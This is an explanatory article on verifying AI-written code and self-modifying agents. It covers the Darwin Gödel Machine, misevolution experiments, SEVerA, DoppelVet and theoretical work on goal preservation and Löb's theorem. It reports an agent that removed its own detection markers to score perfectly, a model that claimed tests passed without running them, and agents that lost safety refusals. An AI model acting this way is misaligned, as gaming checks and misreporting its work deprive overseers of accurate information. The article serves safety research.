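| Situation | Faulty after tests | After AI review | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human reviewers each catch half of what reaches them | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| AI reviewer catches 20% of what the tests missed | 40 | 32 | 16 |
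| People review only 68% of changes | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| Both problems together | 40 | 32 | 21 |

More changes also mean more faults, even if the checks work as well as before. If a team used to let through 10 faulty changes in every 1,000 and now makes 3,100 changes in the same time, it will let through 31 at best.

False alarms add to the reviewers' work. If the AI reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of the 900 correct changes, it raises 45 false alarms along with its 20 correct objections. More than two-thirds of its objections are wrong, and a busy team may start to ignore all of its objections.

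A team can test how much an AI reviewer adds by running it on old changes that passed every check and later caused trouble. For example, OpenAI reports that engineers at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each one. A fair test also includes harmless changes, because a reviewer that objected to everything would score perfectly on the incidents alone.

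### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

Ten faulty changes may be acceptable if they affect the wording of emails, but a single one may be too many if it affects payments. A team can therefore require more evidence where a fault would do more harm. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go in without human review, because people's attention becomes the bottleneck once AI makes code cheap to write. For the shop, the levels might look like this:

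| Possible harm | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Slight and easy to undo | Wording of an email | Tests and AI review; a person checks a sample afterwards |
| Noticeable and repairable | Layout of the order page | Tests, AI review and one person's review |
| Costly or hard to notice | Refund limits, staff permissions | All of these, plus hidden tests, simulated attacks, approval by the rule's owner and a staged release |
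| Irreversible | Deleting customer records | All of these, plus a second human reviewer, a rehearsed recovery and, where practical, a proof of the most important rule |

Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that current evidence supports merging changes without human supervision only when the changes are narrow and a fault would have small consequences. The level should depend on what the changed code can affect, not on how many lines changed, since the shop's whole approval check is two lines long. The agent shouldn't choose the level for its own change, because a wrong label would let it skip the checks.

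A staged release limits the harm from faults that got past review. The shop might use the new refund code for 1% of refunds, then 10%, then all of them, and stop if complaints or errors increase. This works well for frequent faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose the new code pays one refund in 2,000 twice. At the shop's 10,000 refunds a month, a month at 1% covers 100 refunds and has only about a 5% chance of including a double payment. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 6,000 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing one, and somebody still has to notice it. A staged release is even less likely to reveal a missing approval check if all the clerks in the trial are honest.

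If a problem appears, the team can roll back to the previous version, but this is quick only if the team has prepared for it. The old version has to work with any data the new one has written, and somebody must have the authority to order the rollback without a long discussion. In TestMu AI's survey, only 13% of teams had a plan for responding to incidents caused by AI-written code.

Rolling back the code doesn't recover money that the shop has paid out or customer data that the code has leaked. Similarly, if a faulty program removed every copy of a safety warning from an AI model's training data, restoring the old program wouldn't change the trained model. The developers would also have to return to an earlier model or train a new one, so they need to keep earlier models and record which version of the code prepared each model's training data.

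## Checking a system that changes its own code

If an agent's change to the shop's software contains a fault that gets past review, the fault stays in that software, but a fault in a change to the agent itself becomes part of the system that writes the next change, and perhaps part of the system that checks it.

### What a system can change

A system can modify itself without changing its source code. For example, an assistant that saves a note after one task and reads it before the next has changed how it will behave. The table lists six things that existing systems change, with an example from the shop for each.

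| What changes | Example | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The assistant rewords "ask before deleting customer records" | Compare the old and new text; repeat earlier tasks |
| Memory | It notes that customers who got refunds gave high ratings | Read the notes; run the same task with and without them |
| Tools | It writes a function that unpacks archive files | Tests, attacks, code review, proof |
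| Workflow | It starts drafting three replies and sending the best | Test the whole system, including requests it should refuse |
| Code around the model | It changes how it edits files or retries after an error | Tests, code review, proof of what the code permits |
| Trained parameters | It trains on tasks that it wrote itself | Mainly tests of behaviour |

Tools and other code allow the most checks, because their behaviour follows from their text. Instructions and notes are easier to read, but their effect depends on how a language model responds to them, which a reviewer can't work out from the wording. A model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can review line by line.

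The timing of a change also matters. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task, and Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program as it runs. Testing such an agent before it starts work, or reading only its stored files, may miss these changes. To check every change before it takes effect, developers have to make the system stop and submit each one for review.

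### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

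1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent's records of its benchmark attempts go to a language model, which suggests one improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
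5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a program. Its score doesn't have to be higher than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it attempted, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were in the code around the underlying model, which stayed the same (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs). For example, the original agent could only overwrite whole files, while later agents could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

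The gains don't seem to come only from fitting the benchmark. When both agents used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original's score. But selection did inflate one result. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to choose it and only 30.7% on the full benchmark, probably because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

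Keeping weaker agents helped the search, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. As a check on agents, though, the admission rule is very loose. An agent that had dropped a safeguard could enter the archive as long as it could still edit code, and it would have more descendants if dropping the safeguard raised its score. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmark doesn't measure safety. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, kept a record of every change and found no harmful behaviour.

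### A perfect score without the fix

The same researchers also tried to use the system to fix a fault in its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's output without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and using real tools. One agent reached 1.67 with a partial fix, partly by removing made-up results from the model's text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent by removing the markers from its code, against its instructions. The detector could then no longer find imitations, but the fault remained.

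The researchers hid the detector from the agents, and they saw this kind of reward hacking more often when it was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough because the agent could still edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. The agent with the highest score had disabled the check, so selecting for the highest score would have kept that agent.

### Successors in 2026

Newer versions put more of the process under the system's control. The Huxley-Gödel Machine still changes an agent's code, but chooses parents by estimating how productive all their descendants will be. The step that suggests improvements was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes it editable too. In this design, one program contains both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies the program, so the system can rewrite its own method of improvement.

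This matters most outside coding, where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting itself. The system improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and matched the earlier machine's gains on Polyglot. It also gave itself lasting memory and performance tracking. The improved modifying agent still produced better agents when the researchers moved it to a new subject, grading mathematics solutions.

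In the main experiments, the system could not change how parents were chosen or how it was evaluated, although the researchers made a preliminary attempt to let it improve the choice of parents. They acknowledge that a fully self-referential system could also change its evaluation. It could then improve its score by making the test easier, and its developers would need other evidence to notice.

### Four ways to lose safety by accident

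The agent that removed the markers did so to raise a safety-related score. A system can also become less safe while it improves at something unrelated. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution and tests four ways it can happen.

**Trained parameters.** The researchers compared models before and after they trained on tasks they generated themselves. All of the models became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. In two models tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually. An agent that operates a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

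**Memory.** A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and saved the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. In another experiment, the agent handled 100 simulated rounds of customer service, with a test every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

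Researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks each. In the first task, the model could write a tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. In the second, reusing the tool might be dangerous, for instance because an archive was built to overwrite a system file. On average, the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time.

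A program that optimises workflows spent 20 rounds improving how an agent solved short coding problems. The best workflow generated three answers and picked one. When somebody asked for malicious software, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Simple remedies only partly restored safety. The researchers gave the self-trained model extra safety training, told the agent with memory to treat its notes as references, not rules, and added an instruction to consider safety in the selection step.

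| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters (one 7-billion-parameter model) | Safe responses | more than 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than others that self-modification makes systems less safe. The tool experiments have no earlier version to compare with, so they show that the models were careless but not that they became less safe. The agent whose workflow changed was already complying with most harmful requests before the change. The drop in refusals after the coding agent gained its memory may be partly due to the amount of extra text about coding in its input, regardless of what that text said. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones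 may resist these effects better.

Checks can miss sudden and gradual declines for different reasons. If one refund changes an agent's behaviour, a check after every tenth update might not detect the change until the agent has handled many more customers. A gradual decline is easy to miss because each version is only slightly worse than the last.

### Admitting only proved programs

If the developers can write down a rule that every version must follow, they can require a proof that a new version follows it before accepting that version. Retraining makes this difficult, because a proof about an agent normally depends on what its language model does, and training changes that. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by proving that the code around the model has certain properties whatever the model returns.

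The user supplies a precondition, a postcondition and a way of scoring results. Among the programs that provably meet the postcondition on every allowed input, the system looks for the one with the highest average score. It works in four stages:

1. A language model called the planner defines guarded calls, each of which wraps one use of a model in code that enforces a condition on the output.
2. The planner writes a complete agent program in Dafny, using these guarded calls and a library of trusted functions.
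3. Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the user's conditions. If it can't, the planner gets the error messages and tries again.
4. If the model's parameters are accessible, the system trains the model to do better on the task and to satisfy the guards more often.

A guarded call for the shop's refunds might look like this in Python:

```
def propose_refund(request):
    problem = ""
    for attempt in range(5):
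        amount = model(request, problem)
        if 0 <= amount <= limit(request):
            return amount
        problem = f"{amount} is outside the permitted range"
    return 0
```

Here `limit` returns the largest refund that the shop's rules allow for this request. If the model fails all five attempts, the function returns 0, which is within the range as long as the limit isn't negative. The result therefore meets the condition however good or bad the model is, so retraining it can't invalidate the proof.

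Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of task and found no violations of the conditions. One task was to add the annotations that Dafny needs to verify a program, without changing the program itself. On one set of these tasks, a version of the system without the constraints changed the program in 5.1% of its outputs, while the full system never did. The full system produced correctly annotated programs 97.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the unconstrained version. On simulated airline customer service, the constraints cut policy violations from 25.5% to zero and raised the success rate from 44.7% to 52.6%.

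The claim that constraints also improve performance has less support than the claim that they prevent violations. The paper's description of its data split implies that the airline test had about 38 tasks, so the rise from 44.7% to 52.6% is three tasks. The system retrained a language model only in an experiment on mathematical expressions, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0%, or about six more correct answers out of 47. The proofs rule out violations regardless of sample size, provided their assumptions hold.

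One assumption is that the library functions behave as described. In the refund example, the proof would cover `propose_refund` but not `limit`, so if `limit` ignored earlier refunds on the same order, the shop could still pay out too much. Another assumption is that the system correctly translates the proved Dafny program into Python before running it.

The system also doesn't check whether the user's conditions are the right ones. An agent that always refused refunds would satisfy the guard, and so would one that learned to give refunds in exchange for high ratings, as long as each refund stayed within the limit. The system doesn't change the planner, the verifier or the conditions, so the method doesn't show how to verify a system that does.

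### Comparing updates that look the same

A harmful change that breaks no written rule may also leave the score unchanged. One simulation in *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a small room with sushi on a conveyor belt. An agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi, but the check on its updates uses only the task score and the number of steps. Four updates all scored 50 in five steps, though two of them displaced the sushi.

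Any rule that uses only the score and the number of steps has to treat all four updates alike, because it gets the same input for each. Adjusting the threshold can't help. The difference is visible only in what the agent did along the way, and DoppelVet finds it by comparing the proposed update with a similar one:

1. It runs the proposed update on a fixed set of tasks, in a copy of the agent, and records everything that the existing check would see.
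2. It searches for other updates that give the existing check exactly the same information. For a program, it tries other programs. For a written note, a language model changes one condition, such as what the agent must do before using a tool.
3. From these, it picks the update whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposed one. If it finds none that behaves differently, it leaves the agent unchanged.
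4. A language model sees both runs and judges whether the proposed update is riskier. It does this twice, with the runs in opposite order, because order can affect a model's judgment.
5. DoppelVet averages the two risk scores. It accepts the update if the risk is low and the update passes some fixed checks, such as whether its format is valid. If the two judgments conflict, it leaves the agent unchanged.

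Suppose the shop's assistant proposes the note "when a customer reports a damaged item, send a refund". DoppelVet might compare it with "when a customer reports a damaged item, look up the order, then send a refund". If the customers in the test tasks are all honest, both notes give the same results. Seeing the two runs side by side makes the missing order lookup easier to notice.

The researchers followed 464 starting programs in these simulated rooms through ten generations of updates. With the existing check alone, 30.39% became less safe than the original at some point. With DoppelVet, this fell to 0.43%, or 2 of the 464, and both had recovered by the end. The researchers switched off monitoring and rollback, so the improvement came from deciding which updates to accept. DoppelVet also accepted 89.58% of the safe updates it had the chance to accept, so it wasn't simply blocking everything.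 With a rival method, in which four AI critics judged each update without seeing an alternative, 6.68% of the programs became less safe, so comparing an update with an alternative seems to help more than adding opinions.

The gain was much smaller for agents that talk to customers. The researchers used DoppelVet to choose one note from each pair and tested its choices in 176 new conversations. The agent broke a rule in 34 of them, compared with 40 when the existing check chose the notes. In 24 cases the two notes led to different violations, and DoppelVet picked the safer note in 16. Picking at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The comparison was also less necessary for strong models in the simulated rooms, where Claude Opus 5 could already distinguish harmful from safe updates almost perfectly.

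Duan and colleagues point out that preferring one update to another doesn't mean that either is safe. If both notes let the assistant refund without looking up the order, DoppelVet may accept the proposed one. The comparison can detect only harm that is visible in the records of the fixed set of tasks, so it would miss a change that causes trouble only later. Both runs also start from the agent's current state, so if the agent has already lost a safeguard, both updates may lack it and the comparison won't reveal the loss.

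### How small risks add up

Even very good checks miss some harmful changes, and the risk accumulates each time a system modifies itself. Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful change that nobody notices. If the revisions are independent, the chance that 100 revisions introduce no such change is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the risk per revision is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

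| Risk per revision | No unnoticed harm in 10 revisions | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To be 95% sure of getting through 100 revisions without unnoticed harm, a team would need a risk of about 0.05% per revision. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low would require auditing nearly 6,000 revisions and finding no harm that had been missed. Few teams could finish that many audits before they needed the answer, and by then the system might have changed so much that the results no longer applied.

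The calculation overstates the risk if later revisions repair earlier damage. In the DoppelVet experiment, 30.39% of the programs under the existing check became less safe at some point, but only 7.76% were still less safe at the end. The number of revisions that matter may also be small. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates many agents, but a fault matters only if it occurs in an ancestor of the agent that people use.

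In other ways it is too optimistic. A system that tries many versions and keeps the one that scores highest may favour harmful versions, just as an agent that tries many wrong programs submits whichever one passes its tests. A revision can also weaken the checks themselves. Suppose each revision has a 0.1% risk of causing unnoticed harm until the 20th revision damages a check, and a 5% risk after that. The chance of getting through 100 revisions without unnoticed harm is then less than 2%, compared with 90% if the risk had stayed at 0.1%.

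### A procedure for checking successors

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who runs a self-modifying system:

1. Put the checks where the system can't change them. This includes the tests, the written rules, the acceptance thresholds and the code that records what the system does.
2. Save a complete copy of the original, along with its answers to a large set of requests, many of which it should refuse.
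3. Run each proposed successor in isolation and apply the checks that suit the kind of change.
4. Compare the successor with its predecessor and with the original.
5. Release it in stages, and keep every earlier version ready to restore.

The records need as much protection as the tests. If the tools in the Darwin Gödel Machine had written their own log outside the agent's code, removing the markers would have achieved nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest creating an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. The drawback is that the system can't improve any part it isn't able to change.

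Comparing a successor with its predecessor shows what the latest change did, and it is the quickest way to catch a sudden loss of safety. But it can miss a gradual one. Suppose the original refuses 99% of harmful requests, each revision lowers this by half a percentage point, and the team tolerates a drop of up to one point per revision. The first 40 successors all pass, yet the 40th refuses only 79%. In a test of 400 requests, each successor refuses two fewer than its predecessor, which could easily be chance, but the 40th refuses 80 fewer than the original.

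The team also has to separate what may change from what must stay the same. For the rule about customer records, the team should test whether the instructions still contain the line and whether the assistant still asks before deleting a record, because an assistant can keep an instruction but stop following it. If the shop later changes the rule, the rule's owner, not the system, should update the expected answers.

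The team can estimate what share of harmful changes its checks miss by planting some among the real changes, much as mutation testing plants mistakes in code. If 2% of proposed revisions are harmful and the checks miss 5% of those, each revision has a 0.1% chance of introducing unnoticed harm. At that rate, a team willing to accept a 5% total chance of unnoticed harm should stop for a thorough human review after about 50 revisions. Planted changes may be easier to spot than real harmful ones, so the true risk is probably higher and the review should come sooner.

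To roll back a self-modifying system, the team has to restore everything the system can change. If the shop's assistant has learned to trade refunds for high ratings and has a note about this in its memory, restoring last month's code won't help while the note is still there. The team also has to check every version descended from the faulty one, since each may have inherited the fault. A later version may have copied the note into its instructions or trained on conversations that the note influenced.

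## Whether preservation of values can be verified

Comparing a successor with the original can reveal that a system has lost something its creators wanted, but it can't show that the system will keep the rest through many later changes. Since 2001, a few theorists have asked whether a proof could. Most of their work describes idealised agents, so it is mainly useful for clarifying what such a proof would have to assume.

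### Code as a fallible record of intentions

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes that a self-modifying AI should treat its own code as evidence of what its programmers wanted, instead of executing it mistakes and all. A line of code shows only that some programmer thought the line was a good idea, and the programmer may have been wrong. If a programmer writes a craving for ice cream into the source code, Yudkowsky thinks this should have no more effect than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the keyboard.

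The AI tells intentions from accidents by looking at how each part of its code came about. Yudkowsky compares this to typing the word "friendly". If a stray "q" appears after "fr", the typist normally deletes it because they never meant to type it. A bug is likewise a difference between what the programmer meant and what the file contains. The AI should therefore repair it, even in the code that defines its goals, and rewrite itself the way its programmers should have written it.

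This ability would have helped the shop's assistant when its tidying function deleted every copy of the rule "ask before deleting customer records". An assistant built to Yudkowsky's design would check whether a manager or a bug had removed the rule, and would restore it if the cause was a bug.

The AI's goals are provisional too. Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of Yudkowsky's text, explains that an AI that treated its current goals as correct by definition would see any change to them as a conflict with those goals. If the goals are only hypotheses about what the programmers want, a correction is useful information.

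Verification is difficult because the AI has to judge its code by running that same code. Yudkowsky accepts that some circularity may be unavoidable, and expects an AI with a sound core to correct any number of surface errors. But if the part that works out what the programmers meant has a bug, the AI may break correct code while trying to repair it. He was describing a design for a future AI, so he had no working system in which to test whether the core would survive.

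Yudkowsky also argued that programmers can't hold such an AI to a rule that it has no reason of its own to keep. If they write code that makes it believe the sky is green, a mature version will eventually notice the anomaly and remove it. He was assuming an AI that people can't forcibly constrain. For any system that they can constrain, it remains useful to put checks where the system can't change them.

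### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a reason to expect goals to survive self-modification even if nobody designs for it. An agent with a goal picks the actions that it expects to serve that goal best. Replacing the goal is also an action, and it would make all later versions of the agent work towards something else, which is nearly always a bad result by the standard of the present goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a conference talk about the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. While it still loves books, the agent has every reason to guard against such a change.

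Omohundro concludes that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it. He also lists three exceptions:

- The goal may refer to itself. An agent that scores points for having the number zero stored as its goal does best by storing zero.
- The goal may take up so much memory that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile.
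- A different goal may deter enemies. An agent that visibly adopts a desire for revenge makes its threats believable.

*An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis* (Haggstrom, Miller and Yampolskiy, 2020) examines the last exception. In one scenario, an AI gives itself an enormous penalty for ever giving in to blackmail and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so, which gives them less reason to threaten it. Exceptions like this may become more common as AI systems deal with one another.

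### When self-modification is harmless

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent can predict what a change will do and that it evaluates the result by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that both assumptions are essential.

In their model, an agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation. Its policy, π, determines the next action from everything that has happened so far. Its utility function, u, scores what has happened on a scale from 0 to 1. Later steps count for less, because the agent multiplies their scores by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, for every step of delay:

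total value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the score at the first step, u₂ the score at the second, and so on. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

To allow for self-modification, each action also selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. Everitt and his co-workers distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
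- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will stay in charge whatever it changes.
- A **realistic** agent scores the future with its current utility function and predicts what the modified policy will do.

For a realistic agent, the value of taking action a and switching to policy π′ is

Q(a, π′) = E[u + γV(π′)]

where V(π′) is the value, by the current utility function, of leaving π′ in charge from the next step on. E stands for the average over the observations that might follow.

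Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the shop's assistant finds a similar bug, γ is 0.9, and the assistant scores 0.8 a step for handling refunds correctly. After replacing its utility function, it would have no reason to handle them correctly and would score only 0.1 a step by the original function.

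| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Leaves itself alone |

The 1.7 consists of 0.8 for the present step and 0.9 × 1 for all the later ones.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. They prove a theorem for each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent, the always-1 function earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total, so switching to it is always an optimal choice. For the ignorant agent, the predicted future is the same whatever it changes, so it has no reason to avoid a change that damages it. The proof for the realistic agent goes from one version to the next:

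1. The original policy chooses the best actions, as judged by the original utility function.
2. Suppose that the version now in charge also does so, and that it is considering a successor that would act worse after at least one possible observation.
3. After that observation, the successor is worth less than the original policy. After every other observation it is worth no more, because nothing beats the best. The agent gives every observation some probability, so the successor is worth less on average.
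4. Switching to that successor is therefore not a best action, and the version in charge won't choose it. It will choose only successors that also take the best actions, and the same argument then applies to them.

The "only if" part concerns guarantees. An ignorant agent might never modify itself, but nothing in how it makes decisions prevents a harmful change.

The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the agent always finds the best action, knows exactly what each modification would do, and has a utility function that expresses what its creators want. A realistic agent may also tamper with its evidence. The chess program would keep the goal of winning, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins, much as an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that revealed its fault.

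### How small errors can grow

No real system always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but allowed four kinds of imperfection. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best one, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or use the wrong discount factor. In the worst case, imperfect choices make the agent's performance deteriorate exponentially. The other three imperfections cause a loss that doesn't grow with time.

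Discounting is what makes imperfect choices compound. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent accepts any choice within 0.01 of the best. A loss that begins at the next step counts for only 0.9 of its size today, so the agent may accept a successor whose future is 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, worse than the best. By the same reasoning, that successor may accept one that is about 0.012 worse. If ε is the original margin of error, the loss at step t can reach

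min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

| Step | Possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.6 |
| 67 | 10 |

If the agent always chooses the best action but its utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. For wrong beliefs with the same ε, the limit is about 1.7. Both limits are accurate up to a constant factor. The losses don't grow because a perfect optimiser expects no benefit from changing its slightly wrong goal or beliefs, so it passes on the same error.

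Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case. How fast the possible loss grows also depends heavily on discounting. With γ at 0.999, it grows by 0.1% a step instead of 11%. Their model also has no people who correct the system. If developers could measure performance well enough, rejecting every successor that falls too far short of the original would stop the errors from compounding.

In the model, the agent is clearly separate from its surroundings, but a real system can change itself indirectly, for instance by persuading an operator to adjust its settings. The three researchers acknowledge that it may then be unclear what counts as self-modification, and so what a team would have to check.

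### Requiring a proof before each rewrite

As Everitt and colleagues describe it, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite will increase its expected utility before making it. The machine starts with a formal description of its code, hardware, surroundings and utility function. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that switching now is better than continuing to search. Continuing might turn up a better rewrite, so the machine doesn't have to accept the first small improvement.

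Some rewrites are easy to justify with a proof, such as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same result. But proving that a newly trained language model will handle customers better would require a mathematical description of the customers. A Gödel machine might therefore run for a very long time without making its most valuable changes.

The machine may also rewrite the part that searches for proofs. To justify this, the old version has to show that the new one will make good rewrites, even though it doesn't yet have the proofs the new one will rely on.

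### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Let T be a formal proof system that can express basic arithmetic and statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "T proves P". It seems obvious that if T proves P, then P is true, which in symbols is □P → P. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only in cases where it adds nothing:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → P, which means "if T proves this sentence, then P". Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences.

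1. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because it can verify its own proof. From S and □S together, it proves P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
3. If T also proves □P → P, it can combine the two and prove □S → P.
4. This is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By the first step, T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying agents in 2013. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. A considers building a successor, B, that follows the same rule, also using T.

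1. Building B is an action, so A first has to prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because B may meet situations and find solutions that A can't predict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the requirement to allow for this the Vingean principle.
3. A does know B's rule. If B takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe, or □Safe(b).
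4. To conclude that b really is safe, A needs T to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b). A doesn't know which actions B will take, so it needs this for every action open to B.
5. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(b) for every one of those actions.
6. Some of them are dangerous, such as sending all the shop's money to a stranger. T would therefore prove that a dangerous action is safe, and its proofs of safety would be worthless.
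7. So if T never proves that a dangerous action is safe, it can't prove the general statement in step 4, and A can't approve B in this way.

B is exactly as reliable as A, and people who trust T can see that from outside, but the theorem limits what A can prove within T. A can still accept a finished proof, because it can check each line. The obstacle arises only when A has to trust proofs that B hasn't written yet.

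### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

Suppose a program, A, reasons with a formal system T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. A can then trust a successor, B, that uses only T. But B lacks that axiom, so it can trust only a successor with a still weaker system. If the designers start with 100 layers of these axioms, they get 100 successors, each with weaker reasoning than its parent.

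A system A can settle for proving that its successor B never acts without a proof of safety in a fixed proof system T, and that B will build only successors with the same restriction. A can prove this from B's code without proving that T is correct. However, no later version can adopt a better proof system, and someone outside the system has to decide whether to trust T.

Demski and his co-authors credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They look for conditions under which such an agent does not prefer to modify its later self. Properties that persist this way "tile", as identical tiles cover a floor.

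The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is a plan without it that produces the same outward behaviour. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the agent therefore gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent never has to trust a later version of itself, because it has decided everything in advance, and no real system could plan for every situation.

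An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic but may not coordinate with itself. In an example from the paper, such an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, choosing red is worth an expected $5q and choosing green $10(1 − q). When q is above two-thirds, it chooses red, and may do so both times. It would do better by modifying itself to plan both choices together.

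The second theorem assumes that such cases do not occur. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They also try weaker assumptions, but describe all their results as sketches and say that theorems of this kind are far from yielding significant practical advice.

### Values that nobody wrote down

All of these results assume a utility function or a definition of "safe", and none shows that it is the right one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this problem among the ways wiping out humanity is easier than building a good AI. A team could learn to build an AI that provably keeps some property through every self-improvement before learning how to choose a property that does what the programmers think it does.

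The shop's written rules cover refund limits, approvals and customer records. They don't forbid trading refunds for high ratings, because nobody expected the assistant to do it. Suppose the assistant's utility function rewards high ratings within the written rules. The original assistant may handle complaints well because it isn't skilled enough to exploit this. A more capable successor with the same utility function may discover that refunding every complaint, up to the limit, brings the highest ratings. Even though the utility function stays the same, the gap between what the shop wants and what it gets grows as the system becomes more capable.

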